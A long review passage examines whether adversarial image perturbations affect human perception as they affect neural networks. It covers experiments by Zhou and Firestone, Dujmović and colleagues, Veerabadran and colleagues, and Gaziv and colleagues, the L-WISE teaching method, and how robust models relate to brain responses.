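The psychologists Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, instead told people that a machine had given surprising answers to some pictures and asked them to guess those answers. They ran eight experiments, most with about 200 people. Five used "fooling images", synthetic patterns that look meaningless to people but a network confidently assigns to a category. The other three used perturbed digits, photographs with a small patch of noise in one corner, and computer-generated objects with altered surfaces.

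Zhou and Firestone mainly reported the share of participants who agreed with the machine more often than chance. That share was at least 81% in every experiment, and they concluded that human intuition is a good guide to how machines misclassify pictures. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2020) reanalysed the same data by averaging how often people agreed with the machine.

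| Task | Participants above chance | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling images, machine's label or a random one | 98% | 74% | 50% |
| Fooling images, machine's first or second choice | 91% | 62% | 50% |
| Fooling images, 48 labels | 88% | 10% | 2% |
| Same, but asked "What is this?" | 90% | 10% | 2% |
| Patterns like television static, 8 options | 81% | 29% | 12.5% |
| Perturbed digits, 9 options | 89% | 16% | 11% |
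| Photographs with a noisy corner, 2 labels | 87% | 73% | 50% |
| Objects with altered surfaces, 2 labels | 83% | 60% | 50% |

The two measures differ most when there are 48 labels. A participant who guesses at random on 48 pictures will match the machine once on average, so two matches were enough to count as agreement. Zhou and Firestone also counted half of the people with exactly one match as agreeing. Random guessing produces two or more matches 26% of the time and exactly one 37% of the time, so this method would count 45% of random guessers as agreeing with the machine. None of the 335 real participants in the two 48-label experiments matched it on half the pictures or more.

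Average agreement of 10% is still five times the chance rate. To find out why people agreed with the network this often, Dujmović and colleagues took ten of the fooling images and replaced the random alternatives with labels that shared an obvious feature with the picture. For a bright orange curve that the network labelled "volcano", the other options were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". Agreement fell from 49.8% with random alternatives to 28.5%, compared with 25% expected by chance. Participants had apparently used colour and shape to rule out poor answers, whereas the network had picked its label from a thousand with over 99% confidence.

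Agreement also depended on the image. For each of the same ten categories, Dujmović and colleagues had one group of people pick the fooling images that looked most and least like the category, then tested other people on them. Agreement was well above chance for the best images and below chance for the worst, though the network was equally confident about both. Agreement was at chance for static-like patterns that the team generated, and no single pattern did better.

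These results undermine the claim of broad agreement, but the harder tests have their own bias. The experimenters picked the competing labels by eye because they suited the picture, which makes people more likely to choose them. In their last experiment, with images that fooled at least nine of ten networks, agreement was above chance with random alternatives and below chance with competing ones. The rate of agreement between people and networks evidently depends as much on the alternatives as on the images, so any report of it should state what the other options were.

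Zhou and Firestone had anticipated some of this. They suggested that people distinguish between looking *like* something and looking *to be* it, whereas a classifier has to give a label either way. A cloud, for example, can look like a dog without looking to be one. They also doubted that anyone could see a gibbon in the panda picture, where the change is too faint for the eye to see or even for some screens to display. Dujmović and colleagues replied that limited eyesight can't be the main explanation, because networks also fail on changes that people see easily and ignore, such as a new colour or pose.

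Most of the dispute therefore concerns patterns that people can plainly see. Veerabadran and colleagues noted that a person looking at such pictures can make an educated guess about how someone else would answer. They set out to test changes faint enough to pass for harmless noise.

### Two versions of the same photograph

Veerabadran and colleagues showed people two altered versions of one photograph, side by side and without a time limit, and asked which looked more like a stated category. The alterations changed each pixel value by at most 2, 4, 8 or 16 levels. The team designed the perturbations on six standard networks, again with a blur layer, and required them to work when the picture was rotated, shifted or resized, since online participants have different screens. They found no strong and reliable gain from the blur layer.

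Each participant judged 96 pairs, plus eight catch trials with an obvious answer. The task ended early for people who failed one catch trial, or two in Experiment 4. The team asked participants to rely on their own perception but told them it would compare their answers with a machine's.

| Experiment | People | The two versions | Question | Chose the predicted version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 389 | A cat made more cat-like; the same cat made less cat-like | Which is more cat-like? | 53–55% |
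| 3 | 396 | An omelette perturbed towards "cat"; the same omelette with that perturbation flipped | Which is more cat-like? | 55–57% |
| 4 | 389 | An omelette perturbed towards "cat"; the same omelette perturbed towards "truck" | Which is more cat-like? In other blocks: which is more truck-like? | 55–57% |

The last column gives 95% confidence intervals over all four budgets, where guessing would score 50%. The cats, omelettes and trucks are examples; each experiment used four target categories or category pairs. The bias appeared for every category or pair and grew with the budget. With a budget of only 2 levels, it was small but statistically reliable in all three experiments.

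The question in *Experiment 2* was natural, because one cat can look more like a cat than another. But a perturbation that makes a network more confident of "cat" may just sharpen the picture, and one that lowers its confidence may blur it. The choices of people who prefer sharper cats would then match the network's output, even if those people don't share its sensitivity to anything specific to cats.

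*Experiment 3* addressed this by using the same perturbation both as designed and flipped from left to right. This is a stricter control than the upside-down flip used in 2018, because the left and right halves of a photograph usually resemble each other more than the top and bottom do. The two perturbations had identical statistics, but they weren't equally visible once added to the picture. In a separate test, people found the picture with the unflipped perturbation more distorted, so participants in Experiment 3 might have picked whichever picture looked stranger. Veerabadran and colleagues report further evidence that distortion did not drive the choices.

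The design of *Experiment 4* ruled out that explanation, because people saw the same pair under two different questions. Suppose someone prefers the more distorted version and picks it 60% of the time, whatever the question. If it is the cat version, they will agree with the network on 60% of the cat questions and 40% of the truck questions, which averages to 50%. The average can rise above chance only if answers change with the question. The drawback is that the question was nearly meaningless, since neither omelette looks like a cat, and people may have interpreted it in different ways.

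Even Experiment 4 leaves a simpler explanation open. Each of its four pairs of categories (sheep and chair, dog and bottle, cat and truck, elephant and clock) set an animal against a manufactured object. A faint change towards soft, irregular texture or towards straight edges could therefore guide the answers without anything specific to cats or trucks. People would still share this sensitivity with networks, but it would be much cruder. Testing pairs such as cat and dog in the same untimed format would distinguish the two explanations.

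Veerabadran and colleagues also checked whether a few unusual pictures had produced the result in Experiment 4. For almost all conditions, they found no evidence that the biases of individual pictures departed from a bell curve. They found no sign that people were more sensitive to conspicuous perturbations, such as texture in a clear sky. People made few errors on single pictures, even at 16 levels, which also fits a bias that leaves judgements intact.

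### 52% and 85.3%

With perturbations of 2 levels, people in Experiment 4 chose the predicted version 52% of the time. A network that was not used to design the perturbations chose it 85.3% of the time.

The perturbations influence people less than networks, but the two percentages measure different things. A network always gives the same answer for the same pair, so 85.3% is the share of pairs for which its answer matched the prediction. A person's answers to the same pair vary, so 52% reflects both differences between pairs and noise in individual answers. If people chose the predicted version of every pair 52% of the time, a majority vote in a large enough crowd would match the prediction for 100% of pairs. The human figure therefore shows that the influence is weak, but not how many pictures influence people and the network in the same direction.

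The correlation between the human bias and that of an independent network was 0.13, 0.29 and 0.18 in Experiments 2, 3 and 4, but the data for individual pairs are too noisy to show how closely the two agree. Each pair received about 24 answers at each budget, so its rate has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, several times the size of the effect. Noise this large would keep the correlation low even if people and the network agreed closely.

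Inattention explains little of the gap between people and networks. Even if people had ignored the pictures on a tenth of the trials, their rate on the remaining trials would be only 52.2%. Veerabadran and colleagues suggest four larger differences: people learn from much richer experience, use vision for more than labelling, represent scenes in three dimensions, and have feedback connections that most image classifiers lack. Other researchers have linked each of these to greater robustness in networks, but the human experiments did not test any of them.

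### Do people and networks pick up the same statistics?

Convolutional and self-attention networks dominate image classification. Convolutional networks apply small filters across the picture and build up larger features in stages, a design inspired by the visual cortex. Self-attention networks divide the picture into patches and combine information from all of them from the first layer, which has no close parallel in the visual system. If people and networks share sensitivities because networks are built like brains, perturbations made with convolutional networks should affect people more than those made with self-attention networks.

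Veerabadran and colleagues trained convolutional and self-attention networks on the same pictures, and the two reached nearly equal accuracy (86.3% and 86.6%). They then repeated the design of Experiment 4 with perturbations from each. People chose the predicted version 51.5% of the time with convolutional perturbations and 52.5% with self-attention ones, a difference that was not statistically significant.

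In Experiment 5, 396 people directly compared two versions of a photograph, each perturbed towards the same category using a different kind of network, with a budget of 16 levels. People chose the self-attention version 10 to 13 percentage points more often than chance, a far larger effect than any in the separate tests. But Experiment 5 did not include a second question as a safeguard, so a general preference for one kind of picture could have produced the result. Such a preference is plausible because the self-attention perturbations contained stronger edges, and people tended to choose whichever version had more of them (a correlation of 0.16). The team ruled out differences in brightness and contrast as explanations, but not a preference for visible structure.

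Since networks with such different designs both predicted human choices, Veerabadran and colleagues concluded that the common factor lies in the images. They argue that people and networks are both sensitive to higher-order statistics of natural images. Unlike low-order statistics such as average brightness and contrast, these are relations among many pixels, such as the tendency of edges to continue along a smooth outline.

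Experiment 3 fits this account well. Flipping a perturbation weakened its effect, even though flipping leaves the perturbation's own statistics intact and changes only how it combines with the photograph. People must therefore be responding to something that depends on the perturbation and the picture together. The rest of the argument relies on ruling out other explanations, but it rules out few. The two kinds of network differed in design but shared their training pictures, their labels and the task of classifying objects, any of which could explain the overlap with people. None of the experiments directly changed a particular higher-order statistic to test whether human choices changed with it.

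### Work since 2023

As of late 2026, no one appears to have directly replicated Experiments 2 to 4. *Author Correction* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2024) changes only picture credits and references.

Gaziv and colleagues reported an apparently conflicting result in 2023. Perturbations made with a standard network hardly changed what people reported, although those made with robust networks had large effects. Their participants saw one picture for 200 milliseconds and chose among nine animal categories, one of which was usually right. In that task the evidence for the original animal dominates, just as the omelette does in free naming, so a bias of two points between equally poor options would nearly disappear. They also used a single kind of standard network to design the perturbations instead of an ensemble. Both findings can therefore be correct. The ensemble attacks tested by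 Yuan and colleagues, which largely failed on people, fit the same pattern because those participants also had to name a category.

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, extended the idea of shared sensitivities to handwritten digits. Instead of slightly changing existing digits, they generated new ones that left a network uncertain between two readings or that two networks classified differently. They collected 116,715 answers from 246 people. For close to 80% of the images, at least four fifths of the answers named one of the two intended digits, but that figure includes images on which nearly everyone gave the same answer. After standard training, one network's uncertainty barely predicted which digits people disagreed about, with a correlation of 0.08. The correlation rose to 0.74 after the team trained the network on human answers.

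Experiments 2 to 4 show that perturbations of 2 levels can shift people's choices even between pictures that look virtually identical, but some engineers still assume that such faint changes have no effect on people. *Enhancing Adversarial Defense via Brain Activity Integration Without Adversarial Examples* uses brain recordings to help a classifier resist attacks of this size. The recordings come only from people viewing unaltered pictures, on the hypothesis that an attack would hardly change them. The evidence for this hypothesis is a set of image-quality scores, which indicate whether people can see a change. A two-point bias is still compatible with a very small change in brain activity, so the hypothesis may be good enough for defending a classifier.

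### One viewer and a million viewers

A 52% rate is hard to distinguish from guessing in any one person. If the 96 pairs were evenly divided among the four budgets, each participant in Experiment 4 judged 24 pairs at the 2-level budget. Someone guessing would match the network on about 12 of them, and someone with a 52% rate would match it on about 12.5. Showing that one person has this bias would take about 2,500 such pairs, a hundred times as many. The average also doesn't show how the bias arises. Everyone might lean very slightly toward the network's choice on every trial, or people might notice something useful on 4% of trials and guess on the rest, which also gives 52%.

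Suppose that a million people each make one such choice. Without a bias, about 500,000 would pick each option, and chance would typically move that number by only 500. With the bias, about 520,000 would pick the favoured option. That shift is forty times the typical chance variation, so the total would almost certainly move, even though nobody could tell which individuals had changed their answer.

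This arithmetic is why Veerabadran and colleagues warn that an effect too weak to matter for an individual may still be reliable across a population. They add that a computer can automatically generate perturbations designed for a chosen effect and apply them on a very large scale, while viewers dismiss them as noise. Elsayed and colleagues had already imagined in 2018 that someone might try to sway an election by altering a politician's photograph to make the politician look more or less trustworthy.

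The figure of 20,000 assumes that people have no other reason to choose, as with two near-identical omelettes, but most real decisions aren't like that. In the model of evidence and noise, a 52% bias corresponds to a push of 0.05 units. If only 10% of people would otherwise choose the favoured option, the same push adds about 9,000 choices per million. If only 1% would choose it, the push adds about 1,400, and if someone is naming a picture of an omelette and the evidence favours "omelette" by four units, it adds 7. An attacker would gain most where people are evenly torn, as in some close votes and many purchases. But the calculation assumes that a push measured between two pictures side by side has the same effect on a decision about a single picture, which nobody has shown.

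Veerabadran and colleagues tested only object categories and acknowledge that they did not examine practical consequences. Based on their results, an attack might make a politician's photograph look slightly more like a cat. It is not known whether an attack could make the politician look more trustworthy, or whether any such effect would last after viewing or influence voters who know other things about the politician. All the participants were in North America, and the team did not record age or sex, so it could not tell whether some groups are more susceptible than others.

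Researchers could directly test whether these perturbations affect judgments of trustworthiness by showing each person one photograph, with either a designed perturbation or its flipped counterpart, and asking for a rating. They would need about 6,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 standard deviations between the two groups.

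## Changed category reports from perturbations made with robust networks

Perturbations made with standard networks shift human choices by a few percentage points. In 2023, Gaziv and colleagues found that perturbations made with robust networks can change the answer most people give. They tested for this effect because researchers had noticed that the larger perturbations that still mislead robust networks often look meaningful to people.

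### Nine animals and four guide models

Participants sorted pictures into nine categories: dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab and insect. The categories come from Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of ImageNet's thousand narrow classes under familiar names. The guide models were four ResNet-50 networks that differed only in their training. One was standard, and the other three were robust networks trained with L2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10. The team used them to design perturbations at 14 budgets from 0.1 to 50, without using any human answers.

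Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by 200 milliseconds of grey. Nine labelled buttons then appeared in random positions, and participants took as long as they liked to pick the label that best described the picture. The 119 participants worked online in sessions of 130 trials, 100 of which showed test pictures. Another ten trials showed a blue circle or triangle, with matching buttons, to measure how often people answered without paying attention.

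If a participant guesses at random on a fraction γ of trials, the measured rate p̂ of choosing a category differs from the rate p that the same person would show with full attention. The team corrected for this with the formula

p = (p̂ − γ/9) / (1 − γ).

The median lapse rate was 0% and the mean was 4.9%, according to the supplement to *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*, the paper's title at the NeurIPS conference. For a participant with the mean lapse rate, the formula raises a measured 57.6% to 60%, so the correction makes little difference to the results.

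### Away from the true category

Gaziv and colleagues call the effect of an untargeted attack "disruption" and measure it in people as the share of answers that no longer name the original animal. With the robust network trained at a budget of 3, this share reached about 90% at a perturbation budget of 30. The standard network's perturbations had almost no effect on people at budgets where the robust network's were highly effective. Random noise with a norm of 30 also had little effect. People made errors on 13.4% of the noisy pictures and 11.6% of the unaltered ones, a difference within the margin of error.

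A disruption rate of 90% could mean that the perturbation hid the original animal without making people see a different one. Someone who could make out nothing and pressed one of the nine buttons at random would miss the original category 89% of the time. Noise of the same size did not hide the animal, but a designed pattern of that size might still do so.

Viewing time had little effect on disruption. The team repeated the test at a budget of 20, showing pictures for between 17 and 800 milliseconds. Disruption stayed largely stable from 100 to 800 milliseconds, and shorter viewing raised it modestly or not at all. Elsayed and colleagues had suggested that feedback protects unhurried viewers, but it did not protect them against these perturbations within 800 milliseconds, although people examining a photograph at leisure look for much longer.

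### Toward a chosen category

In the targeted experiments, the team perturbed each photograph separately toward each of the eight other categories. At a budget of 30, people chose the intended category 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. The perturbations therefore did more than hide the original animal, because people who were guessing would not favour the intended category.

At the same budget, the standard network's perturbations had no targeted effect, and neither did interpolation, which mixed each photograph with a randomly chosen picture from the target category. A budget of 30 typically covers only about 23% of the way from one photograph to another. Gaziv and colleagues did not try interpolating toward a closely matched picture, which had worked well in two of the three tasks that Yuan and colleagues set.

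The network trained at a budget of 3 produced the most efficient perturbations. They needed a budget of 9 before people chose the target more than 10% of the time, compared with 11 for the network trained at a budget of 10. The team reports 47 for interpolation and 196 for the network trained at a budget of 1, but these figures are hard to interpret because the team describes searching only budgets from 0 to 30. They do not affect the ranking of the best two networks.

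Perturbations made with the most effective network changed people's category reports at a budget of 30, ten times the budget used in its training. Adversarial training had made the network's output stable for image changes of up to 3, but had not directly trained it on changes as large as 30. Gaziv and colleagues point out that there was no guarantee in advance that perturbations of that size would still make sense to people.

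### Other starting pictures and mixed targets

The method also worked on pictures unlike those used in training. At a perturbation budget of 30, people chose the target category for 51% of perturbed pictures when the originals showed the same nine animals but came from a different source, 55% when the originals were arbitrary pictures from the internet and social media, and 70% when they were random noise.

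The team also tried nine new target animals, including koala, octopus and zebra. For each animal, it averaged the network's internal representations of 60 pictures, without training a new classifier, and searched for perturbations that moved a photograph's representation toward that average. People still chose the intended animals well above chance, though less often than in the main experiment.

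Other perturbations targeted two categories at once, such as frog and bird or primate and fish. The results fell short of an even split of answers between the two categories, which would have been perfect success. But the networks often combined features of both animals in one picture, and Gaziv and colleagues observed that they did not simply place the animals side by side. Targeting three categories at once was much harder within the same limit on perturbation size, and success depended heavily on the starting picture.

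### Twice the perturbation

Perturbations had to be about twice as large to disrupt people's category reports as often as those of a comparable network. This was a gray-box test, meaning that the gradients used to design the perturbations came from neither the comparison network nor the participants. When a standard network guided the perturbations, the gap was far larger because they easily misled the comparison network but hardly misled people.

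The factor of two is measured in L2 norm and corresponds to a factor of four in mean squared error. This gap probably overstates how much more stable people are than the second network. That network has the same architecture as the guide and learned from the same photographs, so it is likely to share many of the guide's peculiarities. A perturbation that exploits one of these would affect the network but not a person. A robust network with a different architecture would have made a fairer comparison. As with the recordings from IT, the results are lower bounds on human sensitivity.

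### A small change or a new drawing?

Gaziv and colleagues conclude that photographs have nearby "wormholes", small changes that make a viewer see a very different category. The obvious objection is that, at a budget of 30, the changes may simply add the target animal to the picture, so people who answer "dog" would be describing it correctly.

Several results support the objection. Giving people four times as long to look did not help them recover the original category, as it might have if the perturbation had exploited a weakness of hurried vision. When the perturbations were applied to random noise, people matched the result to the target 70% of the time. Noise contains no animal to misperceive, so the perturbation must have supplied the features they used. In a later paper, *L-WISE*, Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues (2024), including Gaziv, even suggest calling such features "hallucinations",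 because the viewer perceives an object that was never in front of the camera.

The change can be called small because its norm of 30 is less than a quarter of the typical distance between two photographs, and people tolerate random noise of that size. Gaziv and colleagues knew that pasting in an object can alter the reported category with a change of similar size, and they cite the examples by Tramèr and colleagues as special cases. The robust networks add an automatic way to find such changes for many photographs and targets.

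The typical distance between photographs is a generous standard, though, because two random photographs also differ in background, lighting and composition, none of which has to change to turn a cat into a dog. A better standard would be the smallest change that an artist or a cut-and-paste program needs to make people report a different animal, but nobody has run that comparison. The networks' changes might still be smaller, because they can reuse the eyes, legs and fur already in the picture. Talbot and colleagues found that when a robust network strengthens an animal's own category, the pixel changes concentrate near the centre of the picture, where the main subject usually is.

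The objection does little to weaken the wormhole claim, which is about how far apart two pictures are and what people report for each. That claim holds even if the second picture really does show a dog. But Gaziv and colleagues also describe the effects as "bugs" in human visual processing, which implies that people are making mistakes. The experiment cannot establish that people are mistaken, because it has no independent standard of what the altered pictures show.

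The data also do not establish the paper's broadest claim, that wormholes exist near arbitrary starting points. A 60% average could mean that 60% of the perturbations work on everyone, or that every perturbation works on 60% of viewers. The team required answers from only two people for each picture, which is too few to distinguish these possibilities. Gaziv and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know whether every picture has a wormhole nearby, or whether different people share the same ones.

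### What nine buttons leave out

The participants had to choose one of nine labels, so a viewer who saw a cat with a dog's muzzle could answer only "cat" or "dog". If people had named the pictures freely, some might have said "a strange painting of a dog", "two animals" or "I don't know". The noise pictures had the highest success rate, yet Gaziv and colleagues say the method often failed to produce convincing pictures of some target animals from noise. A faint resemblance to a crab may be enough for people to choose "crab" from nine options when the picture doesn't resemble any of the others.

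The forced choice also makes the two-category results ambiguous. If half the answers are "frog" and half are "bird", every viewer may have seen a mixture and picked one animal arbitrarily, or half may have seen only a frog and the rest only a bird. Showing each person the same picture several times, or letting people pick both labels, would help distinguish these possibilities.

Gaziv and colleagues also did not ask people how confident they were or whether they noticed that the picture had been altered. A confident answer of "dog" from someone who sees an ordinary photograph would be a far stronger effect than a hesitant one from someone who sees a cat covered in odd textures. The detection test by Guo and colleagues used perturbations with a norm of 1, so it provides little evidence about perturbations thirty times as large. Nobody has measured how large a perturbation can be before people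 notice it and then tested whether a smaller one can still change the category they report.

### Making pictures easier to recognize

A search that can push people away from the correct category can also be used to favor that category. Talbot and colleagues, including Gaziv and DiCarlo, used a robust ResNet-50 to raise the logit for a picture's correct category. A logit is the score a network computes for each category before converting the scores into probabilities.

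They tested the effect on 62 people, using pictures of 16 kinds of animal. Each picture appeared for only 17 milliseconds, so people often made mistakes and had room to improve. Accuracy rose from 75% on the original pictures to 84% on pictures enhanced with an L2 budget of 20, cutting errors by about a third. The gains were larger for pictures that the network scored as difficult, and they levelled off as the budget grew.

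Three ordinary enhancement methods, including Adobe Lightroom's automatic setting, did not significantly improve accuracy, even though they changed the pictures more, with average norms of 26 to 106. Perturbations from a standard network had a negligible effect. As in the 2023 experiment, a training budget of 3 worked better than 1 or 10. An adversarially trained vision transformer improved accuracy about as much as the robust ResNet-50 did, so the effect is not limited to one network design.

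The same logit also predicts which unaltered pictures people will find difficult. When one trial that a person answered correctly was compared with one answered incorrectly, the logit was higher for the correct trial 72% of the time (chance is 50%). It outperformed earlier measures of difficulty, such as how late in training a network first classifies the picture correctly, even when all of those measures were combined.

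Enhancement can still change what a picture shows. In one photograph of an antelope, the network blurred or nearly erased the buffalo behind it, which helps a viewer who has to answer "antelope" but makes the picture less faithful to the scene. Talbot and colleagues leave open how much of the benefit comes from strengthening existing features and how much from adding new ones.

### Teaching people new categories

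Talbot and colleagues then tested whether enhanced pictures could help people learn to recognize unfamiliar things. They used four species of moth, four kinds of skin lesion, and colon tissue that was either benign or precancerous. They replaced the real names of the moths and skin lesions with "Ajax", "Eris", "Leda" and "Tyro" so that nobody could rely on knowing the real ones.

Each learner completed 128 training trials in eight blocks and received the correct answer after each one. Another 40 trials without feedback tested them on new, unaltered pictures. The method, called L-WISE, changes only the first six training blocks, and does so in two ways:

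- *Enhancement* starts with a budget of 8 and halves it after every block.
- *Selection* draws on the easiest 10% of pictures in the first block and widens the range by 15 percentage points after every block.

A control group saw unaltered, randomly chosen pictures throughout. Other groups received only one of the two kinds of help, either in order or with the first six blocks shuffled to remove the progression from easy to hard. Most groups had about 30 people.

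| Training | Moths: test accuracy | Moths: training time | Skin lesions: test accuracy | Skin lesions: training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 47% | 14.0 min | 38% | 13.5 min |
| Enhancement only | 58% | 11.8 min | 45% | 13.1 min |
| Enhancement only, shuffled | 53% | 15.1 min | 39% | 13.3 min |
| Selection only | 49% | 13.9 min | 44% | 11.5 min |
| Selection only, shuffled | 58% | 12.6 min | 45% | 11.0 min |
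| Both (L-WISE) | 60% | 11.1 min | 47% | 10.5 min |

Guessing would score 25% in both tasks. The paper's headline gain of 33% to 72% is the increase in the margin above chance. For moths, that margin grew from 22 to 35 percentage points, an increase of 57.6% when calculated from the unrounded figures. The 72% gain is for skin lesions, where accuracy rose by 9 points, and the 33% gain is for colon tissue. Training was 20% to 23% shorter in all three tasks, although everyone completed the same number of trials.

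The group that received only enhancement provides the most relevant evidence about perturbations. These learners practised on altered pictures but did better than the control group on unaltered ones, so the network must have drawn their attention to features that real moths and lesions have. For example, it enlarged the distinctive spots on one moth's wings. Merely drawing something people associate with a label would not have helped, because the learners did not know the categories beforehand.

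Combining image enhancement with difficulty-based selection of examples, as L-WISE does, added little to test accuracy. L-WISE scored highest in both tasks, but its lead over enhancement alone, or over shuffled selection, was not statistically significant. Teachers could get much of the benefit by using the network to pick easy examples, without altering the images.

Stronger enhancement was not better for learning. In a pilot experiment with skin lesions, the team started at a budget of 20 and reduced it steadily, but the learners did not significantly outperform the control group. Their accuracy dropped suddenly when the enhanced pictures stopped. Talbot and colleagues suspect that people had learned exaggerated features and could not find the subtler ones in natural pictures. Large budgets also made benign moles all look like smooth, uniform blobs, although real ones vary a good deal.

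### Tests by other groups

As of late 2026, no other laboratory appears to have repeated the nine-category experiment with small perturbations. Gaziv and colleagues have published their code, with instructions for generating the pictures and running the behavioural experiments, so others should be able to replicate it directly. The tests on 16 animals by Talbot and colleagues support the finding that perturbations made with robust networks influence people far more than those made with standard ones, but the two teams share members.

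The closest independent experiment is by Wei and colleagues, who used the same nine categories. They used a diffusion model, a network that generates pictures by gradually removing noise, to make pictures that two classifiers would assign to different animals. They found that people can also disagree about which animal such pictures show. The experiment did not limit the pictures to small changes from an original photograph, so it can't confirm how small a change is enough to alter the category people report.

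Their work with handwritten digits bears on whether different people share the same wormholes. They adjusted a network to each of 18 people's earlier answers, then generated digits meant to make one member of a pair see one number and the other member see another. Among the cases where one person reported one of the two intended numbers and the other person reported the other, the share in which each gave the answer intended for them was about 12% higher than with digits that were not personalized. So some of the sensitivity seems to differ between people, at least for ambiguous digits.

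In *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025), including Talbot and Kreiman, searched for pictures that kept a network's score for a category high while changing the network's internal representation as much as possible. Twenty-five people then classified the pictures into 12 categories. They recognized pictures made with a robust network more often than those made with a standard one, but this advantage shrank when the search changed representations in deeper layers. Robust training thus seems to bring a network closer to human vision in some respects more than in others.

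Reznik and colleagues generated 1,008 pictures that pairs of robust classifiers assigned to different categories, and asked 60 people to choose between the two categories. On the pictures designed to expose its errors, each classifier predicted people's choices only 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, which is about chance. The majority answer of other participants predicted a person's choice at least 85% of the time. The result shows that a robust network can find changes that affect how people categorize pictures without itself categorizing pictures as people do. It does not contradict the 2023 experiment, because these pictures were not small perturbations of photographs.

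### Harmful and beneficial uses

Gaziv and colleagues warn that their findings could help malicious actors disrupt people's perception subtly and without consent, and they call for work on defences. Computing time would not be an obstacle, since the team generated 100 perturbed pictures in under five minutes on one graphics processor. It is much less clear that the attack would be subtle, because nobody has tested whether viewers notice perturbations large enough to change their answers. An attacker who did not mind viewers noticing could use ordinary photo editing instead.

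The benefits they name are enriching perception with the viewer's consent, improving mental health and speeding up visual learning. Only visual learning has experimental support so far, from L-WISE. Talbot and colleagues hope L-WISE will eventually help train pathologists, radiologists and dermatologists, but they advise against using it in medicine without further study. The photographs in their skin-lesion experiment came mostly from people with pale skin, so a network trained on them may exaggerate the features that melanoma has on pale skin. Doctors who learn from its pictures could then be worse at recognizing melanoma on darker skin, where it often looks different and doctors already tend to diagnose it late.

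## Whether robustness makes a model's sensitive directions match the brain's

Perturbations designed with robust networks change monkey neurons' firing and people's answers far more than perturbations designed with standard networks do. One explanation is that robust networks and brains are sensitive to the same small image changes. If that were true in general, researchers could use a robust network to predict which changes affect a viewer without running a new experiment each time.

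### Two kinds of agreement

Most benchmarks measure how well a model predicts a neuron's responses to ordinary photographs. A model can also predict which small changes to a photograph raise or lower the response. This *local agreement* depends on gradients. If r(x) is the neuron's response to picture x and m(x) is the model's prediction, full local agreement at x means that ∇m(x) and ∇r(x) have the same direction and length.

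A model can predict a neuron's responses to photographs almost perfectly and still have the wrong gradient. Suppose that pictures vary in only two ways, a coarse one, c, such as the shape of an outline, and a fine one, f, such as a faint texture. Across ordinary photographs, c has a standard deviation of 10 and f has a standard deviation of 0.1. The neuron's response equals c. Model A predicts c, and model B predicts c + 10f. Because f hardly varies, B's extra term has a standard deviation of 1, and B's predictions correlate with the neuron's responses at 0.995.

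Now an experimenter changes a picture by a distance of 1 along each model's gradient. For model A, this changes only c, and the neuron's response rises by 1, as predicted. For model B, it changes almost only f, and the neuron's response rises by 0.1 instead of the predicted 10. The two gradients are 84 degrees apart, although the experimenter could barely distinguish the models using photographs.

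Wang and colleagues explain how ordinary fitting can produce models like B. Natural pictures vary a lot in some directions and very little in others, especially in fine detail, so regression estimates the weights on fine detail poorly. In the example, with 800 photographs and noise of 5 in the neuron's responses, the fitted weight on c would typically be wrong by 0.02 and the weight on f by 1.8. Real pictures have many directions of fine detail, and the errors on 32 of them would combine to a length of 10, as large as B's error. Experimenters usually penalize large weights, which reduces these errors but doesn't correct a network whose features already depend on fine detail.

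This theory also accounts for an odd result from the control experiments in monkeys. Images designed on some models fail to drive neurons, yet those same models can predict which images from other models will work. Model B likewise correctly predicts a rise of 1 for the change designed on model A, because model B is wrong only about f, which that change does not alter.

A flexible readout hides further differences. *Modeling Visual Cortex with Layerwise Multiscale Manifold Capacity Maximization* (2026) notes that a regression can draw on so many network units that similar accuracy does not imply similar features. It therefore limits the number of units each prediction can use, with limits ranging from 5 to 1,000. With very few units, trained networks were generally easier to distinguish from networks with random weights.

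Another remedy is to compare models with the brain using synthetic images instead of natural ones. Choksi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Effectively robust models better explain brain data on out of distribution stimuli*, compared 70 networks with human brain scans. Networks that performed better on unfamiliar kinds of images also more closely resembled the higher visual areas V4 and IT, but only when the scans came from people viewing synthetic images. The study concerned changes such as altered texture, not adversarial perturbations, but it too suggests that natural photographs can hide differences between models.

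### Why robust networks have meaningful gradients

In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues proposed that adversarial perturbations exploit real regularities in pictures. Many patterns too faint for people to notice help to predict the label, and ordinary training does not discourage a network from using them. To test this, they perturbed photographs until a standard network assigned them new labels, then trained a second network on the perturbed photographs with those labels, most of which looked wrong to people. The second network still classified ordinary test pictures far better than chance, so the perturbations must have contained patterns that also occur in real pictures of the new class. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* likewise treats successful attacks as evidence that networks rely on features that predict labels well but are brittle and unlike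 those people use.

Adversarial training penalizes a model for relying on such features. Suppose the outline feature c averages 6 for cats and −6 for dogs, while the faint texture f averages 0.2 for cats and −0.2 for dogs. Individual animals vary around these averages with standard deviations of 4 in c and 0.05 in f, so c predicts the animal fairly well and f predicts it almost perfectly. The weighted sum that makes the fewest errors gives f 213 times as much weight as c, and it classifies virtually every unaltered picture correctly. But an attacker with a budget of 1 can move a typical cat's f from 0.2 to −0.8, and the classifier then gets virtually every picture wrong.

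If training includes the attack, the best weights change greatly, and c gets about five times the weight of f. This classifier is right on 93% of unaltered pictures and 90% of attacked ones. It loses some accuracy, as real robust networks do, because it largely ignores f, the better clue. Its gradient points mainly along c, so changing its answer requires altering the outline, which people can see.

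The argument explains why a robust network's perturbations look like changes to objects rather than noise, but it doesn't guarantee that the network uses the same features as people. Adversarial training removes a network's reliance on patterns that a small change can reverse. A large area of blue behind an aeroplane predicts the label and is hard to reverse with a small change, so a robust network may still rely on it.

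### Simulated attacks on models of human brain scans

In *Small-scale adversarial perturbations expose differences between predictive encoding models*, McNeal, Deb and Murty (2024) tested small adversarial perturbations on encoding models fitted to human fMRI scans. Models that predicted the scans about equally well differed in how easily a small perturbation could change their predictions. Robust training made the models more stable but less accurate at predicting brain responses. Readouts that used few of a network's features were usually more stable than those that used many.

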